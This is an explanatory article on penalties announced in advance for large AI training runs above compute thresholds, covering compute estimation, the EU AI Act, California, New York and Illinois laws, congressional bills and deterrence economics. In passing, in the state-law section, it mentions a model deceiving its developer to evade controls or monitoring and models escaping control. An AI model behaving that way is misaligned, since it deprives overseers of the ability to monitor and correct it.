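# Penalties announced in advance to deter unsafe large AI training runs

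## Training runs, compute thresholds and announced penalties

An announced penalty is a sanction whose trigger and size, or at least upper limit, a government publishes before anyone commits the offence. Speeding fines are an example. In the 2020s, legislators began to apply such penalties to the development of large AI models. Some laws and bills attach duties to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, and they state the penalty for a breach in advance. They aim to deter breaches by leading the developer, meaning the company or other body that trains the model, to expect the sanction.

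### Counting the operations in a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on data, measuring how far the output misses the target, and adjusting the parameters slightly. A training run is this whole computation. Most developers begin with pre-training, a long phase on general data, followed by post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers.

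Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Thresholds refer to the total over a training run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", would occupy about 5,300 chips for ten weeks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's research centre also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, found that real runs usually achieve 20 to 60 percent of a chip's theoretical speed. The developer would therefore need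 roughly two to five times as many chips.

Developers have two ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed which the run achieves. A model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, at 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, comes out at about 10²³ FLOP. The other method starts from the design of the model:

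C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. The factor of six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token: about two to run the model over the token and about four more to learn from it. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of training compute estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement. Thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart, so errors of this size matter only for runs close to a threshold. An honest developer of such a run may not know whether a duty applies, and a dishonest one could use the uncertainty to argue that it does not.

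It is harder to decide which computation to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and that developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. The AI Act uses a broader count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must include, for instance, the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even for discarded samples, but may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Later developments support the broader count. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, a share they say they would not have anticipated a year earlier.

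### Why regulators use computation as a trigger

To prevent harm, a regulator needs a measure that is available early. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, but its developer can estimate the computation from the planned design and the amount of data. Large runs require thousands of chips and a lot of money, so companies plan them carefully. Erben and colleagues infer, from limited public information, that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the threshold. This timing matters because the threat of a penalty can only influence decisions the developer has not yet made.

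In principle, outsiders can also check how much computation a training run used. Companies that rent out computing power can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without looking at the customer's data or code. So far, though, regulators have relied on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it reviewed had an independent technical way to confirm that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

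A high compute threshold also has the advantage of covering few firms, because computation costs money and universities and start-ups fall below it. At rental prices that Heim and Koessler admit are optimistic, a final run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, before salaries and experiments. This advantage is shrinking as chips become cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, has listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, and in a separate projection it expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030. Regulators will have to raise the threshold or supervise many more models. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European figure to 10²⁶.

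The main weakness of the measure is that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call it "only a very crude proxy". They reason that more computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, that lower error tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but each of these correlations is loose. Risk also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself, and a count of operations measures neither.

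The proxy also becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold lets through steadily more capable models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. Some computation has also moved from training to use, as current systems often improve their answers by working longer on each question. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the European threshold and its American and British counterparts do not cover this computation. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a capability that once took 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the system does more computation in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning and computation at the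 time of use as growing in relative importance.

Most specialists conclude that a compute threshold should only select models for closer review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that legislators use training compute, if at all, as a cheap initial filter. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would also use it as an initial filter and base decisions about safeguards mainly on tests of what a model can do. The AI Act partly addresses the limits of a compute threshold by providing that the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute falls below the line.

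### Three kinds of rule

How much the proxy's crudeness matters depends on the rule a legislature attaches to the threshold. The legislature may ban runs above the threshold, require permission for them, or allow them but impose safety or disclosure duties. Here, an "unsafe run" means one above the threshold that breaches the applicable rule, whether or not any harm follows.

A ban treats every run above the threshold as unsafe, however careful the developer. The clearest examples come from proposals for international agreements rather than national laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that four would prohibit training above a set figure, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of the four add a lower tier, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, in which training would need a licence or monitoring. A ban is simple to state, and a breach is simple to prove, because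 the regulator has to establish only the size of the run. A ban also relies more heavily than any other rule on compute as a proxy for danger. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds are effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold remain harmless.

Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure such as computation should trigger only light requirements, which is an argument against basing a ban on it. Supporters of a ban reply that the better measures come too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the means to pause AI development worldwide, rejects capability tests as the primary trigger because they can miss unknown risks, but would use them to adjust the compute threshold over time. The disagreement depends on how bad an undetected danger could be. Prohibiting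 many harmless runs may be justified if a single run could cause irreversible harm, but is wasteful if the likely harms are smaller and can be corrected.

A permission rule leaves the decision on each run to a regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. Under such a rule, a run is unsafe if the developer starts it without permission or departs from the conditions attached. Two technically identical runs can therefore differ in legal status if only one has permission. The regulator sees the plan before the run begins, but it needs the staff and knowledge to judge it, and a slow or poorly informed regulator may delay runs that pose no danger.

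Some rules, such as the AI Act, impose duties on developers who reach the threshold but leave the run itself lawful. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model meets or will meet the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under such a rule, a run is unsafe when the developer omits one of these steps. This definition includes a late notice from a company that guards its model well, which endangers no one, and excludes dangerous runs below the threshold. Proof is also often harder, because a regulator that has counted operations to show that a duty applied must still show that, for example, a risk assessment was inadequate.

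### Penalties before harm and liability after it

All three rules can carry an announced penalty, and a breach alone is enough to trigger it. Under ordinary liability law, by contrast, somebody must first suffer a loss, and a court then decides whether the developer caused it and how much the developer owes. The prospect of a lawsuit may also deter, but the developer cannot look up the amount beforehand and may expect that no victim will be able to prove causation. For the gravest risks, if the damage exceeds everything the company owns or cannot be undone, a later judgment cannot fully compensate the victims.

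An announced penalty need not be a fixed sum, and it can take effect later than the duty it enforces. Under the AI Act, the European Commission sets each fine within a published ceiling, taking account of factors listed in the Act. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as it reminded developers in its July 2025 guidelines.

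### Deterrence and the developer's response

Deterrence researchers describe a sanction by its certainty (how likely a violation is to lead to it), severity (how much it hurts) and celerity (how quickly it follows). Any of these can be weak while the others are strong. A ruinous fine has little certainty if the regulator cannot find undeclared runs, while a modest fine may be almost certain for a company that reports its run and then misses a deadline. As for celerity, Erben and colleagues put the length of a leading training run at two to four months, so a case that takes three years may end long after the developer has sold the model and replaced it.

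A developer facing such a rule may comply, for instance by notifying the regulator on time and carrying out the required tests. It may instead choose evasion, which means breaking the rule and hiding the breach, for example by training a model above the threshold and reporting a figure below it. A lawful challenge is made openly and breaks no rule. Under the AI Act, a developer may argue in its notification that its model, despite crossing the threshold, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission must then accept or reject the argument. Defiance is open refusal to obey, or further violation in reaction to a sanction. A company would be defying the regulator if it publicly continued a run after being ordered to stop, but not if it obeyed the order while contesting it in court.

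Some conduct that looks like evasion complies with the law. A developer may design its model to stay under the threshold, for example by fine-tuning a smaller existing model or by relying on more computation after release. These are two of the four routes that Ansari takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. If the rule covers only training above the threshold, the developer has not broken it and cannot be penalized under it. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute creates an incentive to design around it. A heavier penalty strengthens that incentive, which only a better definition can remove.

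A legislature sets the threshold and the duty, and announces the penalty. The developer then compares what it would gain from a violation, in earnings, savings or a lead over rivals, with the expected penalty, which depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the sanction. If it goes ahead, the regulator may or may not detect the violation and, if it does, may or may not impose the sanction. The developer responds by complying, concealing more carefully, going to court or defying the order, and its competitors revise their own estimates based on what they have seen.

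Any deterrence happens when the developer makes its estimate, before there is any violation to detect. The later steps influence that first decision only through what the developer believes about them, so even excellent means of detection do not deter a developer who is unaware of them. This also makes success hard to observe. A year without fines could mean that every developer obeyed or that the regulator missed the violations. Even if all developers obeyed, they might have done so more because of reputation or their own safety policies than because of the penalty. Researchers have studied these questions mostly in individuals and in other industries, where violations are more numerous and the record is longer.

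## Penalties in current laws and bills

By the end of 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted penalties for developers of models above a compute threshold, although the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws prohibits large training runs. Most of their fines are for failing to assess a risk, publish a document, report an incident or follow a safety plan. Bills before the United States Congress go further, including one that would imprison people who develop a prohibited system, but none has become law.

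| Law or bill | Threshold | Who is covered | Punishable act | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk | Companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market | Breach of the Act's duties; withholding information or access; ignoring a measure the Commission requests | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
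| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
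| | | | Developing, deploying or operating a model without a filed disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus failure to obtain an independent audit | As in New York | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for the daily fine | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
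| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Defined by capability | Companies and individuals | Developing or deploying superintelligence; breaking a pause on advanced AI | 20 years in prison; for companies, dissolution or loss of authorisation and assets (accounts differ) | New federal department | Not enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of advanced AI systems | Refusing to take part in federal testing; deploying without taking part | No stated maximum; at least $1 million a day | Department of Energy runs the tests | Not enacted |

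### Fines under the EU AI Act

The AI Act permits by far the largest fines of the four laws. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover, so the maximum fine is largest relative to turnover for start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold little.

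The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine for breaching a safety duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, or for obstructing its supervision, for example by giving misleading answers to a request for information or denying it access to a model it wants to evaluate. The Commission may also ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that does not comply is liable to the same fine. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

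The maximum fine is the same for all general-purpose models, but providers of models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold have more duties they can breach. One is the duty to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Developers usually learn this before the final pre-training begins, so the deadline can pass while the run is still in progress. A late notice is the clearest case in which the Act could penalise a developer during training.

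### Models that a developer keeps in-house

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. It is disputed whether they also apply to a developer that trains a model above the threshold and uses it only internally. This matters because an unreleased model can still be stolen or escape its developer's control. It can also be commercially valuable, for instance if the company uses it to write software or develop its next model.

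The argument that the EU AI Act excludes models used only by their developers rests on the Act's articles. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the EU market, and defines making it available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uses its own model only internally has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. On this reading, a developer could train a model with ten times the Act's computation threshold and use it internally for years without committing a breach that the Commission could fine.

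The argument that the EU AI Act covers some unreleased models rests on recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the Act covers a model whose internal use is essential to a product. The European Commission took this view in its 2025 guidelines, which list such use as an example of placing a model on the market. The Act might therefore cover an unreleased model that generates the training data for a company's public chatbot.

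The broader reading draws on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot extend it. It also strains the ordinary meaning of "supply", which does not easily cover a company's use of its own model. The narrow reading would let a developer avoid all supervision of its most capable model while selling products that depend on it, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of controlling systemic risk. Even if the broader reading prevails, a developer could argue that a particular internal use was helpful but not essential. The Court of Justice would have the final say, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind it.

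The Commission has a stronger case for fining a developer that intends to release the model in Europe. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, so the duty to assess and reduce risks would apply from then on. A developer could object that Article 2(8) exempts all development before release, but the duty to notify the Commission of a model that will meet the threshold would make little sense if no duty could arise before release. A developer with no plans to sell the model in Europe has a much better argument that the Commission cannot fine it.

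### What the state laws punish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York later amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. In early July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which is modelled on both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states as well as elsewhere in the country.

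All three laws apply to a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California statute, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much computation, so its legal status can change on the first day of a run. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the corresponding section of the RAISE Act, has the same wording.

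SB 53's fines apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model in California must still publish a basic report when it releases the model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to do so. At the rental prices quoted earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford with almost no revenue. In the EU, the same start-up could be fined up to €15 million.

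For large developers, California fines four kinds of failure:

- failing to publish or submit a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's safety framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the developer's own safety framework.

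The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the section that sets the RAISE Act's fines, lists the same four violations. Illinois adds a fifth, failure to obtain an independent audit, and is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, requires an audit every year from 2028. The auditor must report any material deviation from the act's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An audit could therefore provide evidence for the other fines.

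A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including security against theft, the use of outside evaluators and the response to incidents.

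The developer decides what to promise on each topic. If it promises to test every model for a dangerous capability and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a fine, but if it promises only to "consider" testing, there may be nothing to enforce. The fine makes existing promises more credible but gives developers a reason to promise less. The laws partly limit this effect by making frameworks public and by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. According to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a framework there must also describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while a framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" them. Neither state sets a minimum level of safety that every framework must reach.

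### How the amounts came down

Legislators in both California and New York reduced the penalties before their laws took effect. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law sets it at $1 million. In New York, an amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximums to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027. The law enacted in Illinois has the same $1 million and $3 million limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

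These amounts do not grow with the size of the company or of the training run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have tied its fine to the cost of the computation, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Up to the ceiling, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, but SB 53 does not say what counts as one violation. If a developer fails to submit four quarterly risk summaries, the attorney general could argue that there were four violations, with a ceiling of $4 million, and the developer could argue that there was one continuing omission.

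The three states' fines can also add up. Duties under the California and Illinois laws apply in addition to those under other laws. Once all three states' duties are in force, a developer that publishes no framework could in principle owe $1 million in each state, which is still only $3 million in total for a first offence.

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. New York and Illinois state expressly that their laws give private individuals no right to sue over violations. California lets employees responsible for managing critical safety risks sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach, but such a lawsuit does not lead to the civil penalty for the breach.

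### Which penalties reach training itself

Most duties in the state laws apply at or after release. By the time it deploys a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that describes the model's intended uses and summarises the risk assessments. All three laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a developer that never does this does not have to publish the report, however large the training run.

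Other duties apply before release. The framework must address the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model internally, so a developer could be fined for neglecting a promised safeguard while the model was still in-house. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state laws are clearer about in-house models than the AI Act, which leaves the status of such models to interpretation, but the state fines are far smaller.

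However, the decision to start, continue or stop a training run is not one of the framework's ten topics. A developer may commit in its framework to, for example, halting training if a model shows a certain capability, and it would then risk a fine for continuing. A competitor that made no such commitment could lawfully continue an equivalent run.

The duty to report incidents can also arise during training, but only in limited circumstances. California lists four types of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The theft of a frontier model's parameters therefore does not trigger the duty until someone is hurt. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that this was a deliberate change, made while the bill was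 before the legislature. The fourth type requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for a report, and the Illinois text allows 72 hours. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

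Only one type of fine in the state laws applies to development itself. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. Violators face a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois text contains nearly the same rule. A developer could incur the fine during a training run, even if it never released the model.

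The statement contains the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact persons. It does not describe the planned run or its safeguards, so a developer can meet this duty by filing it, however dangerous the run is. The penalty for a full year without filing would be $365,000. The rule could still help a regulator by creating a public list of large developers, which would make it easier to notice a company that had not filed. The penalty clause in both states also has a minor drafting flaw. It refers to a "large frontier model", which is not a defined term, although "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" are. A court would probably read the clause in line with the duty it enforces, but a developer contesting a fine could raise the point.

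Illinois will phase in its fines. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit obligations start a year later. The state therefore cannot fine a developer for departing from its framework throughout 2027, because Illinois law will not yet require one.

Federal law could displace some of these state penalties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where the act strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California may also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, and breaking the federal rule then counts as violating the state law. The Illinois text allows this substitution for all of the act's requirements, but only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits.

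### Bills in Congress

The most severe proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models that meet certain technical criteria, and separate approval to deploy them.

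The ban depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' later announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. This test is narrower, so a developer's system might meet the first definition but not the second.

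A capability test measures danger more directly than a count of operations, but a developer may not know whether a model will match human performance until training has finished. Under a ban on development, the developer may already have committed an offence by then. Tom's Guide reports that the bill's criminal penalties apply to people who violate the law recklessly, which in criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. If so, the bill reduces this problem, because an engineer whose model turned out to be unexpectedly capable would have a defence unless they had ignored clear warnings.

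Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the sponsors' summary, this penalty would apply to anyone who violates or tries to circumvent the ban or the pause. Tom's Guide reports that it would apply only to certain company decision-makers and people unaffiliated with a company.

Accounts of the penalty for companies differ more. The early summary calls the penalty a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter. Tom's Guide instead reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Sanders still used the original phrase in his statement of 23 September,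 according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, so the dates of the accounts do not explain the difference. The phrase may be the sponsors' shorthand for the sanctions that Tom's Guide lists. The two versions might have much the same effect on a company that only develops AI. A conglomerate would not survive dissolution, but it might continue its other businesses after losing its authorisation to develop AI.

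The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it a slim chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and noted President Trump's resistance to greater oversight. Tom's Guide still listed the bill as in committee on 6 November 2026, three days after the elections. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

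The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and training data, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would prohibit deployment by developers that do not comply and fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. The fines would cover refusal to cooperate and unauthorised release, but a developer that submits to the programme could continue training. A bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would also impose daily fines, reportedly of up to $250,000 per violation.

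In September 2026, while these bills were pending, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditing. It carries no legal sanction, so a company that abandoned its commitments would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the government, but not a fine. California could still seek up to $1 million under state law if a large developer falsely claimed in public that an outside auditor was checking its safeguards against catastrophic risk.

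## How large a penalty has to be

Under current laws, the maximum fines for developers of models above a compute threshold range from $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a large company in the EU. Whether a fine is large enough to deter a developer depends on what the developer would gain from a violation and how likely it thinks it is to pay. Economists have a standard way of combining these two quantities, developed for offences such as theft, tax evasion and pollution. Applying it to AI assumes that a company planning a training run weighs its options in a similar way.

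### The basic condition

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as an economic problem in which the public chooses how much to spend on catching offenders, how heavily to punish them and in what form. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out the offender's side of the problem. Someone who cares only about money, and is neutral towards risk, commits an offence if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A developer of this kind therefore complies when

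pF ≥ g

The smallest penalty that deters a violation is F = g/p, where g is the gain from the violation and p is the detection probability, meaning the chance that the regulator both finds the violation and imposes the penalty. At that size, the expected penalty, pF, equals the gain. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which make an expected punishment of $100. If the detection probability halves, the penalty has to double.

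The gain includes only what the developer gets by breaking the rule instead of obeying it. A company that skips $20 million worth of required safety tests gains $20 million, plus whatever it earns by releasing the model sooner. Profits it would have made even if it had obeyed the rule do not count.

Real companies may be easier to deter than the condition implies. Polinsky and Shavell show that a smaller fine can deter people who dislike risk, because they mind a small chance of a heavy loss more than its average cost. A large company with many shareholders is probably close to risk-neutral about a fine it can easily afford, but less so about one that threatens its survival. A smaller fine can also deter a developer that worries about its reputation or about the harm itself.

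### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

A legislature can base a fine on the harm a violation causes or on the offender's gain. The harm-based fine is F = h/p, where h is the harm and p is the probability that the offender is fined. Polinsky and Shavell trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. On average the offender pays for all the harm it does, so it offends only if it gains more than that. In their example, a firm can either discharge a pollutant or pay to take it to a waste site. Under a harm-based fine, it pollutes only if transport would cost more than the damage, which is the best outcome for society under the theory. The state can set this fine without knowing the firm's gain.

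A gain-based fine, F = g/p, deters every violation that brings in g or less, whether or not the harm exceeds the gain. It suits rules that the legislature wants everyone to obey. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a society that gives no weight to an offender's gain would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. Stigler thinks people normally give no weight to the gains from serious crime, and doubts that anyone sees social value in what an arsonist gets out of a fire. Most people would probably also see no social value in the profit a company made by exposing the public to a risk of mass casualties.

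The harm from an unsafe training run is also very hard to calculate. When harm is uncertain, Polinsky and Shavell use expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If skipping a safeguard makes the catastrophe more likely by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 billion, and with a detection probability of 30 percent the fine should be $3.3 billion. If the increase is one in a million, the fine should be $3.3 million. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which probability is closer to the truth. The monetary cost of a disaster that killed a large part of humanity would be as contentious as its probability.

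A company's gain from a faster release is easier to estimate, since its budgets, sales forecasts and internal messages may show what it expected. But the company holds this evidence, and the legislature has to set the maximum fine years before anyone else can examine it. Legislators therefore tend to use a figure that is simpler to establish, such as a fixed sum, a share of turnover or a share of the training run's cost.

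### An illustrative case

This example uses invented numbers to compare these fines. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion plans a training run that will cost $1 billion. It would gain $500 million by breaking a safety rule, mostly because the model would reach the market earlier. It believes the regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding the violation and fining it. A fine has to be at least $500 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.67 billion, to deter this developer.

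| Maximum fine | Amount in this case | Deters gains below |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $1 million | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| 10% of the run's computing cost | $100 million | $30 million |
| 30% of the run's computing cost | $300 million | $90 million |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $180 million |
| 3% of turnover, paid three years later | $600 million | about $118 million |
| Fine needed in this case | $1.67 billion | $500 million |

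None of the first five fines is large enough to deter the developer. The flat fine and the fines based on computing cost are smaller than the gain, so they would fail even if the developer were certain to pay them. The turnover-based fine would work if the detection probability were at least 83 percent.

Delay weakens a fine because the company can invest the money until the fine is due. If the developer expects a return of 15 percent a year, a $600 million fine due in three years is equivalent to paying about $395 million today. The fine needed would have to rise from $1.67 billion to about $2.5 billion to make up for the delay. A legislature could instead charge interest from the date of the violation, at the rate the developer could have earned.

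Fines of this size can still deter violations that bring smaller gains. If the developer gained only the $20 million saved on safety tests, a fine of 10 percent of computing cost would be enough, because the expected penalty is $30 million. The flat $1 million fine would still be too small. Whether a fine deters a developer therefore depends largely on whether it would break the rules to save money or to get ahead of its rivals.

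### Racing for a market

A lead over rivals can be worth far more than any money saved by skipping a safety step. Suppose developers are competing for a market worth $100 billion in profit to the winner, and skipping a safety step raises one developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The violation is worth $5 billion to that developer. If the probability of detection is 30 percent, a fine would have to be $16.7 billion to deter the violation, which is more than 80 percent of the developer's annual turnover. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would not deter it even if detection were certain.

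This calculation assumes that one company takes the whole market. If several companies can share it, a few months' lead is worth less and a smaller fine is enough. The assumption matters because each additional percentage point adds $1 billion to the gain and $3.3 billion to the required fine. A developer that believes the race is winner-takes-all will be hard to deter, even if that belief is wrong.

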